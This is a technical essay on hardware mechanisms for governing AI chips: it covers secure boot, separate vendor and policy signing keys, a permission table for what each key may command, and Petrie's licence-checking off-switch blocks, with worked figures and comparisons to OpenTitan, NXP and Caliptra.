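# Hardware-fixed limits on what each signing key may command on a governed AI chip

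## Chips that obey signed commands, and what their buyers fear

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator (a processor that trains and runs large AI models) with a built-in mechanism that makes some of its use depend on signed permission or signed rules. The permission might be a licence, a signed message that lets the chip keep computing for a set time or a set amount of computation. A rule might cap the number of chips that can work together on one job, or confine a chip to one region. Much of this technology is old. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), pointed out that Apple uses it to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and argued for using it in AI policy. The newer question is who besides the manufacturer should hold a key.

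### From power-on to running code

Signed commands rely on digital signatures. A signer keeps one number secret, the private key, and publishes a matching number, the public key. The signer uses the private key and a file to compute a short string, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that file, but nobody without the private key can produce one that passes. If even one bit of the file changes, the check fails. The chip needs only the public key, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no private key to steal, as Petrie (2025) notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

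When a chip powers on, the small controllers that manage its memory, clocks and power have no instructions except those in the boot ROM. This is the first code the chip runs, and it is fixed at manufacture, so even a signed update cannot change it. The boot ROM code copies in firmware, usually from a memory chip on the same board. Firmware is low-level code that runs the chip's internal controllers, and a signed update can replace it. The boot ROM code checks the firmware's signature against the chipmaker's public key before running it. If the signature passes, the controller runs the firmware, which typically checks the next piece of software in the same way. If it fails, startup halts. This chain of checks is called secure boot.

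The public key must be stored where the chip's owner cannot rewrite it. It can be stored in fuses, which are bits that the factory can set once and nobody can reset, or in the chip's wiring. Petrie prefers wiring for the key that checks licences, because someone could write the wrong value into fuses after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, as having keys fused onto it at manufacture and a secure boot that verifies signed firmware.

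Fuses can also store a counter that can only go up. This suits rollback protection, in which a chip runs only firmware whose version number exceeds a value in secure memory, so an owner can't reinstall an old version with a known vulnerability.

Whoever holds the private vendor key determines what code can run on every chip of a given model, regardless of whose building the chip is in. Secure boot verifies who signed the code but does not examine what the code does.

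### What the permission is for, and why two parties would sign

Export control is the nearer-term use. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who has it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a Malaysian shell company, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Chips that needed a new licence periodically would have been less useful to a smuggler. The mechanism has to work by withholding permission, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to stop.

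The more distant use is in agreements between states. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that major powers will not restrain their own AI industries without credible evidence that rivals are doing the same. Ordinary inspection would expose secrets, and there may be no inspector every party trusts. Their proposal, FlexHEG, would put a programmable "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, where it would monitor the chip and enforce agreed rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) imagines a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members could require chips that slow down or stop working without ongoing approval.

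CNAS's 2024 design already called for signed, up-to-date firmware and a signed, up-to-date licence. The firmware more or less has to come from the chipmaker, which owns the design and holds the key that secure boot checks. CNAS left open whether the licence should come from the chipmaker or from a regulator. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governance authority itself. If the chipmaker holds it, then one company, and in practice the government with power over that company, sets the terms on which everyone else computes. Rival states are unlikely to sign a treaty that allows this. But if the treaty body took over the firmware key as well, it could run any code it liked in every member's data centres.

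One proposal is therefore to split signing authority between two keys. The chipmaker keeps the vendor key and signs firmware. An oversight body holds a policy key, whose signature the chip requires on licences or usage rules. Several states might hold the policy key jointly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes approval by *k* of *n* parties, so that no party could impose excessive restrictions alone.

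### Least privilege

Splitting the keys still leaves open how much each one should be allowed to command. The usual rule is least privilege, one of eight principles for protecting information in computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko (2017) was still presenting the eight from the original page in *CSE 127*, a university security course. Under least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also pointed out that if someone suspects misuse of a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit, which a suspicious chip buyer will appreciate.

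The same eight principles include separation of privilege, which holds that a lock needing two keys is more secure than a lock needing one, because no single accident or breach of trust can open it. Its examples are bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons. A chip with a vendor key and a policy key doesn't necessarily follow this principle. If the vendor key alone can install firmware and the policy key alone can issue licences, either holder can act without the other, so the chip's safety depends on how tightly each key's powers are limited.

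What a signing key can command depends partly on what the receiving circuitry lets a signed file do. In Petrie's off-switch design, a valid licence can only add to the usage allowance, a counter that the chip draws down as it computes. A thief with the licence key could let chips run for longer than the authorities wished, but could not use a licence to read anyone's data. Signed firmware can do far more. Petrie and Aarne quote a description of one controller on Nvidia's chips, the GPU System Processor, as having "full access to everything in the GPU", including memory controllers.

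Proposals for multi-party approval can blur the difference between limiting who can approve a command and limiting what the command can do. Petrie and Aarne give sample code that computes a fingerprint of the firmware file, counts valid signatures from distinct authorised signers, and accepts the update once there are *k* of them. The code doesn't check what the firmware would do. Requiring five signatures instead of one makes it harder to get a bad update approved, but it doesn't limit what an approved update can do. Petrie and Aarne also suggest requiring a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a specified range. The range does limit the effect of the change, but only as long as something enforces it. If firmware enforces it, the holder of the vendor key may be able to replace that firmware.

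### Four fears

Prospective buyers of thousands of these chips have several worries, which tend to be raised together, as in Nvidia's dispute with China over alleged back doors. These worries need to be considered separately because a design can resolve one without resolving the others.

An AI company's chips hold its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its training data and its code, so the obvious fear is that the chips will be used to spy on it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that careless designs could help governments expand surveillance, and that companies may worry about their trade secrets. The Clipper chip, a device from the US National Security Agency, is a bad precedent because it had a built-in back door through which officials could reach private data. CNAS contrasts it with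 Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that restricts what software a device can load while protecting its owner's privacy. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would be able to see all the information and instructions passing in and out of the chip, which would make it useful for spying as well as monitoring. Its proposers want the whole design to be open-source and auditable so that all parties can trust it.

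A buyer may also fear functions that the seller never disclosed. Without leaking anything, a hidden function could corrupt a calculation or switch off a safeguard for anyone who knows how to trigger it. Petrie requires that nobody be able to use the off-switch circuitry to manipulate computations secretly, and Petrie and Aarne list intentional security flaws separately from back doors for surveillance and control. Inspecting the chip on delivery helps with functions already in the silicon, but not with code that arrives two years later under a valid signature.

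Buyers also fear being cut off by a mechanism that is working as designed. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because it creates a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable. A cutoff doesn't require malice, either. Petrie points out that if someone destroyed every copy of the licence-signing keys, the chips would be permanently disabled.

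Even a well-confined policy key doesn't remove this fear. A restrict-only key can't sign anything that adds a function, runs new code or releases data. It controls only how much of the chip's existing function is available. Such a key can't be used to spy or to plant anything, but it can still turn the chip off.

The remaining fear is that the rules will change after purchase. CNAS presented this as an advantage, because a simple software update could apply new export regulations to chips already in the field, but for the buyer it makes the terms of sale provisional. The buyer may not be able to refuse an update, since Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block a chip that had not installed new firmware for, say, three months. Many of those updates would be security fixes that the owner wants anyway. But an update could also change who has to approve later updates.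 It could also let a key do something the original limits forbade, a change called widening, which can undo whatever comfort the buyer took on the other three points.

Both CNAS reports say that on-chip governance needs no secret monitoring and no back doors. That is fair, but a buyer also wants to know whether the key holders could add either one later. Restricting the content of future updates was a key requirement of the original FlexHEG idea, but Petrie and colleagues concluded that it was most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. They were considering a programmable processor that would enforce rules not yet written. The problem is smaller, and perhaps solvable, for a fixed circuit that accepts a handful of commands.

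### How far along the field is

This technology exists mostly on paper. Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026 and sorted 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms into four tiers: currently deployable; near-term, which needs engineering but no fundamental research; requires R&D, for plausible ideas without a working prototype; and speculative, for concepts with no clear route to being built. The mechanisms most similar to a two-key chip are among the less ready.

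| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remote attestation (a chip's signed proof of its own state) built on existing commercial features | Near-term |
| The same, resistant to determined attackers | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Compute licensing enforced in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
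| Multi-party cryptographic control of training runs | Speculative |

These are one author's readings of public documents, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The last row in particular needs interpretation. Counting signatures is easy, and Petrie and Aarne's sample code for it fits on a page, but no prototype exists. Ansari found the surrounding procedures unresolved, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys, and what happens when one of them doesn't answer.

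CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop its architecture, and Ansari allows another four years for the chips to become widespread. Much of the development work is on physical security. The H100's existing protections serve cloud customers who share hardware, and, according to a RAND report that Ansari cites, they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

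No AI chip on sale is publicly known to have a policy key separate from its vendor key. Ansari's survey found none, and it probably wouldn't place hardware-enforced licensing in a tier for mechanisms without prototypes if such a chip were shipping. The H100 has the vendor's part of this design, since it checks signed firmware against fused keys. The closest commercial product to the policy part is Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already present in a processor, but Intel controls both the firmware and the licences.

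## Deciding what each key may and may not command

No one is known to have shipped a two-key AI chip, so a designer can decide what each key may do before drawing any circuits. The designer first lists what needs protecting and every command the chip will accept. The designer then assigns each command to the vendor key, the policy key, both keys together, the owner, or nobody, and records the reason. These assignments form a permission table, and any command that works on the finished chip but is missing from the table is a defect.

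### Listing what to protect and every command

The owner has the most to lose: the model weights, training data and code in the accelerator's memory, the correctness of its results, and the use of the chip. The oversight body has to protect the usage allowance and the current rules, which some owners would like to loosen. Both parties depend on the stored public keys, the fuses and the counter that blocks old firmware, because anyone who could rewrite those could take over everything else.

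Listing the commands is harder, because several of them don't look like commands. A designer thinking about firmware and licences can easily forget the debug port or the procedure for retiring a lost key. In the chipmaker NXP's older boot system, for example, the device maker signs a file of boot commands as well as the code itself. NXP's *Code-Signing Tool User's Guide* (2024) describes one of these commands, Unlock, which stops the boot ROM from locking certain features. These include JTAG, a debugging port through which an engineer can halt a processor and read its memory, and "field return", a state for chips sent back for repair. So a key that seems only to approve boot code can also open the debug port. NXP limits the damage by requiring the command to include the 64-bit identity number of one device before it unlocks either feature.

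OpenTitan, an open-source design for a small security chip, has a shorter list. Its *Secure Boot* document names six commands that other software can leave for the chip to carry out at its next start. One does nothing, and the others enter a rescue mode, choose which copy of the firmware to boot, raise the minimum firmware version, release the chip from its owner and activate a new owner. The project's draft ownership design also lets the owner list which commands the chip will accept during rescue, and the chip refuses the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder called this fail-safe defaults, and it suits a permission table because the chip refuses any command that someone forgot to list.

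What a key can do may also depend on the stage of the chip's life. OpenTitan's boot ROM rejects the chipmaker's test keys on a chip in production use but accepts them in the factory test and repair states. Caliptra is an open-source security block that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes it, says a well-known test credential fills the slots for vendor and owner credentials when the chip isn't in its production state. The command that moves a chip into its repair state is one of the most powerful it accepts, because it can change the answer in every other row.

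### A worked permission table

The table below gives an example for an imaginary two-key chip in normal use. "Consents" means that the chip won't act on the signed command until its owner approves. The licence gate is a fixed circuit that checks licences and can only allow or stop the computation it controls.

| Command | Vendor key | Policy key | Both keys | Owner | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
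| Issue a licence | | Signs | | | |
| Change a rule within its fixed range | | Signs | | | |
| Replace the policy key | | | Sign | | |
| Load controller firmware | Signs | | | Consents | |
| Raise the minimum firmware version | Signs | | | Consents | |
| Retire a vendor key in favour of a factory-installed spare | Signs | | | Consents | |
| Unlock debugging or the repair state on one named chip | Signs | | | Consents | |
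| Read the accelerator's memory | | | | Alone | |
| Write any other fuse | | | | | Forbidden |
| Widen a rule's range | | | | | Forbidden |
| Change the licence gate | | | | | Forbidden |

A licence needs only the policy key's signature because issuing licences is the oversight body's job. Requiring the vendor's signature as well would let the vendor, or its government, cut chips off by refusing to sign.

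Replacing the policy key requires signatures from both the vendor's key and the current policy key. The vendor's signature is required so that a thief with a stolen copy of the policy key can't install a new one and shut out the oversight body, and the policy key's signature is required so that the vendor can't choose the regulator. The owner gets no veto, because an owner who was buying licences from that thief would use it to block the replacement of the stolen key. An owner who controls the chip's connections can still keep the replacement message from reaching the chip. The new key can do only what the table's other rows allow, whoever holds it.

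Firmware has to come from the vendor, and requiring the owner's consent addresses the fear that the rules will change after purchase. SPSDK's *AHAB*, the documentation for one of NXP's signing tools, provides a precedent for a second signature. It includes a template for "double authentication", in which the device maker also signs NXP's own security firmware. The oversight body could add a third signature. Another reviewer would make it harder for a vendor to get bad code through, but the oversight body could then veto security fixes. The body mainly cares about the licence gate, which firmware can't change on this chip.

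Raising the minimum firmware version is permanent. A vendor who set the minimum above any existing version would leave the chip with nothing it could boot. The chip should therefore reject any minimum above the version it is running, even if the owner agrees to it. Retiring keys could also leave the chip unable to boot. NXP's *Secure Boot on i.MX 8 and i.MX 8X Families using AHAB* (2019) describes chips that give each device maker four root keys. The chip can revoke only the first three, and never the one that signed the boot file in use, so at least one key always remains valid.

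The vendor's engineers sometimes need a debugger to diagnose a faulty chip. The owner has to agree because a debugger may be able to read memory. The command that enables the debugger names one chip, so a file signed for a chip on a repair bench doesn't work on a whole data centre.

Consent needs its own key, which must be replaceable when the chip changes owners. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a process in which the previous owner normally endorses the new owner's keys. The chipmaker can endorse them too, though this is expected to be rare. On a governed AI chip, that exception could let the chipmaker appoint a compliant new owner and get its consent. Only the current owner should have the right to name a new owner.

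Because of the forbidden rows, the vendor can't correct a mistake in the fuses, the oversight body can't respond to a danger that falls outside the ranges, and no one can fix a bug in the licence gate. A designer who can't accept one of these limits has to move its row out of the forbidden group and tell buyers.

Checking the table row by row can miss commands that are more powerful in combination. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could specify a minimum firmware version, so that owners can't put off updates indefinitely. An owner who refused version 12 would lose the use of the chip once licences required it. The two key holders could therefore make the owner consent to any code the vendor was willing to write. On the example chip, a licence should contain only the chip's identity, the amount of use allowed, and whatever the chip needs to reject an old or copied licence.

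### Ordering commands by danger

A licence is the least dangerous of the signed commands because it can contain very little. If the circuit reads one number and adds it to an allowance, the worst licence anyone could sign is one with the largest possible number.

A parameter within a fixed range can do more, but an engineer can still test both ends of the range and the values between them. If a rule caps the number of chips that may work together and its range includes zero, anyone who can change the cap can also switch the chips off. Parameters should be quantities such as a speed, a count or a duration. A range offers little protection when the parameter is a memory address or a destination for log files, because a valid value might still send data to the wrong place.

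New code is the most dangerous, since the format of a firmware file says almost nothing about what the firmware will do.

Petrie and Aarne propose requiring more signatures for whole-system updates than for parameter changes, which roughly follows this order, but they don't specify the numbers. Suppose that *n* states, say seven, hold the keys jointly. If a command needs *k* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block it.

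| Command | Signatures needed, out of 7 | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 2 | 6 |
| Parameter within a fixed range | 4 | 4 |
| New code | 5 | 3 |

A high threshold makes sense for code because refusing to sign leaves the chip as it was. Refusing to sign licences eventually stops the chip, so if licences also needed five signatures, any three states could cut off a rival. With a low threshold, however, two dishonest signatories or two stolen keys could keep smuggled chips running.

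Petrie and Aarne would also let an update change which parties vote and how many votes each type of update needs. Five signatories could then use one update to reduce every threshold to one vote. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a promise never to deploy certain types of update would need "unmodifiable structure in the guarantee logic". The example chip goes further by not letting the policy key authorize any new code, so even all seven policy signatures can't install firmware.

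### A precise definition of restrict-only

To test whether a policy key really is restrict-only, an engineer needs a more exact definition than the informal one given earlier.

Let *F* be the set of functions that the chip has when it leaves the factory. Let *s* be a policy state, meaning the contents of every counter and register that a policy-signed message can alter, and let *P*(*s*) be the set of functions that the chip permits in that state. The policy key is restrict-only if two conditions hold:

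- *P*(*s*) ⊆ *F* for every state *s* that any sequence of policy-signed messages can produce.
- Nothing that the chip outputs in response to a policy-signed message depends on the owner's data.

"Any sequence" includes messages that no honest signer would send. For example, if an overlong licence could overflow a buffer and make the chip run part of the licence as code, the key would fail the first condition, even if every properly formatted licence were harmless.

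The definition of a function must also include its correct result. If a policy state lets the chip multiply matrices but makes some answers slightly wrong, that state isn't a restriction, because incorrect multiplication isn't in *F*.

The way the designer divides *F* into functions can create a less obvious problem. If "send data over the network" and "encrypt network traffic" are separate entries, a policy state that permits sending and forbids encryption would pass the subset test while exposing the owner's data. Real chips do have signed settings that control protective features. On some NXP chips, according to SPSDK, a field in the signed boot file determines whether the glitch detector stays on after startup. (A glitch detector detects the sudden electrical disturbances that attackers use to make a security check pass when it should fail.) The designer can avoid this problem by treating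 each function and its protections as one entry, so that the policy key can only remove them together.

Under this definition, a licence that enables a chip and a command that disables it are equally restrictive. In both designs, *P*(*s*) is *F* until the licence's allowance runs out or the disable command arrives, and the empty set afterwards. Both sets are subsets of *F*, and neither design has to output any data.

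If no message arrives from the signer, a chip that needs licences eventually stops, while a chip that waits for a disable command keeps running. Messages might stop because the signatories have fallen out or lost their key, or because the owner has unplugged the cable. Oversight bodies would therefore want licences, and buyers would generally prefer the disable command. Whether a key is restrict-only does not affect this disagreement.

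The vendor key can't be restrict-only, because loading firmware means running new code. Its limits have to apply instead to what the new code can reach.

### Chips that already limit their keys

Hardware designers have given different keys different powers for years, usually to protect a device maker or its customers rather than to satisfy a regulator. The main question for each design is whether silicon or replaceable firmware enforces the limits.

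OpenTitan's draft ownership design divides the owner's authority among several keys. The owner key signs the chip's configuration, application keys sign the owner's firmware, an unlock key opens the chip to a new configuration, and an activate key confirms the change. This lets an owner store the most valuable key offline and use the others day to day. The draft calls the unlock key "very powerful" and lets the owner restrict it. In one mode, it can open the chip only to a new configuration from the same owner, so a thief couldn't use it to give the chip to someone else. In another mode, it can't unlock the chip at all. Each ownership command must also include a random number that the chip replaces after every successful command, so no one can record an old command and reuse it.

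This is close to what a governed chip needs, but firmware called ROM_EXT enforces it. The chipmaker signs ROM_EXT and can update it, so a new version could ignore the owner's settings. The boot ROM enforces a much simpler rule about which chipmaker keys are valid at each stage of the chip's life. Firmware can also set a lock that hardware then holds. In the configuration in OpenTitan's *SiVal ROM_EXT*, the chipmaker's section of the one-time-programmable memory is locked and unreadable by the time the owner's code starts. This protects the chipmaker from the owner, but it wouldn't help an owner if the chipmaker released a ROM_EXT that left the lock open.

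NXP's i.MX 8 processors work similarly. The boot ROM checks NXP's signature on the security firmware, and that firmware checks the device maker's signature on everything else. A device maker can also use a root key to certify a subordinate key. NXP's signing guide shows that the certificate has an eight-bit permissions field, and a separate architecture specification explains what value to use. Eight bits allow at most eight yes-or-no permissions, few enough for a buyer to review in an afternoon. But NXP's firmware presumably interprets this field, since it checks the device maker's files. If so, whoever signs that firmware would control the limit.

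The most useful precedent for limiting a vendor key is *Automatically Evicting an Owner of a Security Processor* (2023), US patent application 2023/0015519. In its design, the key that starts the processor also determines which hardware controllers the code can reach. Code started with the equipment manufacturer's (the "owner's") key can write fuses but can't reach the USB, storage or network controllers, while code started with the customer's (the "renter's") key can reach those controllers but can't write fuses. So if the manufacturer's key leaked, a thief couldn't use it to get at the customer's storage. The sample code sets these limits before it starts any code signed by either party. If there is no valid customer key, it disables everything except the key slots and then boots the manufacturer's code. Otherwise, it locks the fuses and boots the customer's code.

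On a governed AI chip, the same technique could let vendor firmware manage clocks and power without giving it access to the accelerator's memory. If the isolation worked, people could know that the firmware couldn't read the model weights without having to understand the firmware itself. Unchangeable boot code would have to set the limits, because a replaceable version could leave out the line that locks the fuses. The application does place unchangeable boot code at the start of the chain.

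Buyers would like the rest of *Automatically Evicting an Owner of a Security Processor* less, because the processor evicts the customer automatically if the customer's key fails to start the machine, the manufacturer's key works and the processor detects that it is in a factory. In the example table, this eviction would amount to replacing the owner's key without the owner's consent. One suggested way to detect a factory is to read the signal on a pin, which someone with access to the board could probably fake. The document is a patent application, so it doesn't show that anyone has built the chip.

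CHIPS Alliance's documentation for Caliptra calls for "dual signature verification of equal imposition", a precedent for requiring the owner's approval as well as the vendor's. As part of this verification, the boot ROM computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the vendor's public keys and compares it with a value in the fuses. CHIPS Alliance specifies that the boot fails if the two differ. Smart cards have the longest list of separate powers. pygp's *Constants values*, part of the documentation for a smart-card programming library, lists 20 application privileges, with separate entries for locking the card, terminating it and managing its contents. An application that can lock a card doesn't automatically get the right to load code, and a policy key needs the same separation.

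| Design | Limit on the key | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan, chipmaker's keys | Valid only at certain stages of the chip's life | Boot ROM |
| OpenTitan, owner's keys | One kind of command each | Firmware that the chipmaker can update |
| NXP, subordinate keys | Eight permission bits | Probably NXP-signed firmware |
| CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra, vendor's keys | Must match a fused hash | Boot ROM |
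| *Automatically Evicting an Owner of a Security Processor* | Which controllers the code can reach | Boot ROM, if built as described |
| Smart cards, as listed by pygp | Named privileges | The card's system software |

In the designs built so far, the boot ROM mostly enforces simple rules, and the detailed permissions are in firmware. OpenTitan's designers keep the ROM as simple as possible because nobody can update it after manufacture. A permission table in silicon has the same constraint, so each added row is more logic that has to be right the first time.

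## Building a licence check that can only stop or allow computation

In the example permission table, the policy key routinely issues licences, so the licence gate is a natural part to build first. The most detailed public design of such a gate is Petrie's embedded off-switch, which spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across an accelerator. Each block controls a small piece of the chip's ordinary logic and halts that piece when its permission runs out.

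### How one block checks a licence

A block keeps a counter, its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Every licence goes through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number intended for a single use.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, which holds the policy key.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the owner loads the licence onto the chip.
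4. The block checks the signature against a public key in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the chip's wiring.
5. If the signature is valid and the licence matches the nonce, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
6. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation that its piece of logic performs.
7. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts that logic.

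The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice, because the block makes a new nonce for each licence and an old licence won't match it. A licence copied to another block fails because it doesn't match that block's nonce.

Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted, so an ordinary microcontroller on the chip can carry nonces out and licences in. This suits a two-key chip, where the vendor's firmware would run on that microcontroller. Bad firmware could stop the chip by losing licences, but it couldn't forge one.

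A random nonce doesn't identify the chip it came from, so an approved owner could submit nonces from a smuggler's chips and pass the licences back. To catch this, the authoriser would have to notice that the owner was requesting more licences than its declared chips could use. One of Petrie's alternative blocks would help, because its nonce consists of the block's identity number and a count of the licences it has used. The block records the count in one-time-programmable bits, and about 2,000 bits are enough for one licence a day for five years.

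The logic under a block's control can be very simple, as long as the chip can't work properly without it. Petrie suggests an adder, or a switch that sends data packets left or right depending on one bit of their address. The design has thousands of blocks so that someone tampering with the chip would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic next to them. This repetition protects the authoriser from the owner but does not limit the policy key.

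### Checking the numbers

Petrie estimates that the signature checker in each block needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use

40,000 × 10,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5% of them.

A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Petrie assumes 36 × 10¹² earlier licences and finds a probability of about 10⁻²⁵ that a new nonce matches one of them. The division is right, but the licence count is about ten times what the paper's inputs give. With 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day, five years would produce 3.65 × 10¹² licences. The published total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip.

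The slip makes no practical difference, because even if all 10 billion blocks on those million chips made a new nonce every second for five years, the expected number of matches would be about 0.0000002. A faulty random number generator that repeats its output is a much more realistic danger, and Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to guard against it.

The gate count is less reliable. Petrie takes it from Erich Wenger and Michael Hutter's *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes a processor with the equivalent of 8,958 gates that works on a 163-bit elliptic curve. A curve of that size is too small for a new design. According to AQtive Guard's *Weak cryptography keys*, 160-bit curves provide around 80 bits of security, while the US standards institute NIST recommends at least a 224-bit curve, which provides 112.

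A larger curve needs more gates. Wenger and Hutter (2011), in *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations*, needed 11,600 gates for a 192-bit curve of a different type. Both figures cover only point multiplication, the slowest step in checking a signature. The full check also needs a hash function and some more arithmetic.

Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add glitch detectors and defences against side-channel attacks, which deduce secrets from a circuit's timing or power use. Side-channel defences matter less here because the block holds only a public key, but it would still need the glitch detectors.

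If a stronger curve and better protection tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would use 1.5% of an H100's transistors, and 1,000 blocks would use 0.15%. Petrie's estimate looks optimistic, but the blocks would still be a small part of the chip.

The number of signatures might be a bigger problem. Every block has its own nonce and so needs its own licence. At two licences per block per day, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second, all made with a key that the oversight body is trying to guard closely. Weekly licences would cut this to about 17,000 a second.

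### An allowance running down

Suppose a block controls one adder, which performs 1.5 billion operations per second without a break. Each licence adds 10¹⁵ operations, enough for 7.7 days.

| Time since power-on | Event | Allowance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The chip powers on | 0 |
| Moments later | The first licence arrives | 1.000 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 days | The adder has used 0.648 × 10¹⁵ | 0.352 × 10¹⁵ |
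| 5 days | The second licence arrives | 1.352 × 10¹⁵ |
| 15.4 days | No more licences have arrived | 0, and the adder halts |

If the authoriser decided on day 6 that this owner should stop, the chip would keep working for more than nine days. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but require more signatures.

The allowance is measured in work rather than time, so if the adder were busy only half the time, the same two licences would last a month. An owner can build up a reserve by loading licences faster than the chip uses them, but the reserve is lost when the power goes off. A power cut on day 8 would erase 7.4 days of permission, and the adder wouldn't work again until a new licence arrived.

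### Why a licence can do nothing else

The block is restrict-only because of how its parts connect. Let *a* be the allowance and *f* the function that the controlled logic performs, such as addition. A valid licence for an amount *L* adds *L* to *a*, and each operation subtracts 1 from *a*. One wire, the enable line, runs from the counter to the controlled logic, and it is on when *a* is greater than zero. The set of permitted functions is therefore {*f*} when *a* > 0 and empty when *a* = 0. Both sets are subsets of what the chip could do when it left the factory, as the first condition in the definition of restrict-only requires.

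The second condition rules out leaks of the owner's data. A licence has no field for requesting data, and the signature checker does not need a connection to the accelerator's memory. The block does send out nonces, which could carry data if someone had tampered with the nonce generator.

The circuit still has to be built carefully for this argument to hold. Wenger and Hutter's processor, the source of Petrie's gate count, is a 16-bit microcontroller, so a block based on it would run a small program. If that program is in ROM, no licence can replace it. The processor also keeps its program and its data in separate memories, so it can't run part of a licence as code. If every licence had the same length, there would be no length field for an attacker to falsify.

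If the counter is too narrow, adding a very large licence could make it wrap round past its maximum to a small number, so that the licence takes permission away. A counter that stays at its maximum avoids this. At the rate in the example, a 64-bit counter would take about 390 years to run down from full.

Having thousands of blocks creates a less obvious problem. Each has its own allowance, so an authoriser could renew 9,999 licences and withhold the last. Even with an honest authoriser, blocks that do more work would run out first. Petrie relies on this fragility for security, since a chip with some broken parts produces faulty results. But correct results are part of the definition of a function. A chip that keeps running with a few disabled adders could give its owner wrong answers without warning, so the chip as a whole would not be restrict-only even though each block would be.

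One remedy is for a halted block to withhold its output, so that the logic waiting for the result stops too. An adder that outputs zero when halted, or a packet switch that sends every packet left, would be much worse. The designer could also add a shared wire that stops the whole chip cleanly when any block's allowance runs low. An attacker who cut that wire would gain little, because the individual blocks would still halt.

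The limit also depends on the licence containing only a quantity. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that looks similar but gives its key holder much more power. The gate runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An outside authority encrypts and authenticates each job for the accelerator, and the gate checks the whole job before releasing any of it. A job is a list of settings, including where to find the inputs and the model weights, where to put the results and when to start. The gate then writes these settings into the accelerator. The authority's key is therefore not restrict-only, because anyone who has it could point the accelerator at the wrong weights or make it overwrite earlier results.

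El-Hadedy's work is still the best evidence that engineers can build and verify a gate like this. In hardware tests, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 attempts to run an altered or repeated job. El-Hadedy also proved 33 properties of the release logic for every possible input, in about 15 seconds of computing time. Two of these properties are that the gate writes to the accelerator only after the decryption circuit has reported a valid job, and that it never reads from the accelerator. To check that the proof could catch mistakes, El-Hadedy put twelve bugs into the design one at a time, and the proof failed each time.

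An engineer would have less to prove about Petrie's block. They would need to show that the allowance rises only after the signature checker reports a valid licence, and that the enable line is on only when the allowance is above zero. But El-Hadedy's proof applies to the circuit's source code, so a buyer would also need evidence that the factory built the circuit as the code describes.

### What the design secures and what it leaves to auditors

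Petrie's main security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. A second goal is to protect the owner, so that nobody can exploit the blocks to "block legitimate usage of chips" or to "secretly exfiltrate data from chips or manipulate computations". The design achieves some of this through its structure and relies on auditors for the rest.

The licence check protects data well against the holder of the policy key, who can sign only licences, but not against whoever designs or manufactures the chip. The adder inside a block handles the owner's numbers, and a packet switch handles the owner's packets, so a dishonest manufacturer could add wires that copy them. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of the manufactured chips.

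A licence also cannot be used to manipulate results, such as by making an adder give the wrong answer, provided that the chip stops cleanly when a block's authorisation runs out. Only an audit can show that a block has no hidden input that changes its results. The authoriser needs an audit too, to confirm that no route through the chip bypasses the blocks.

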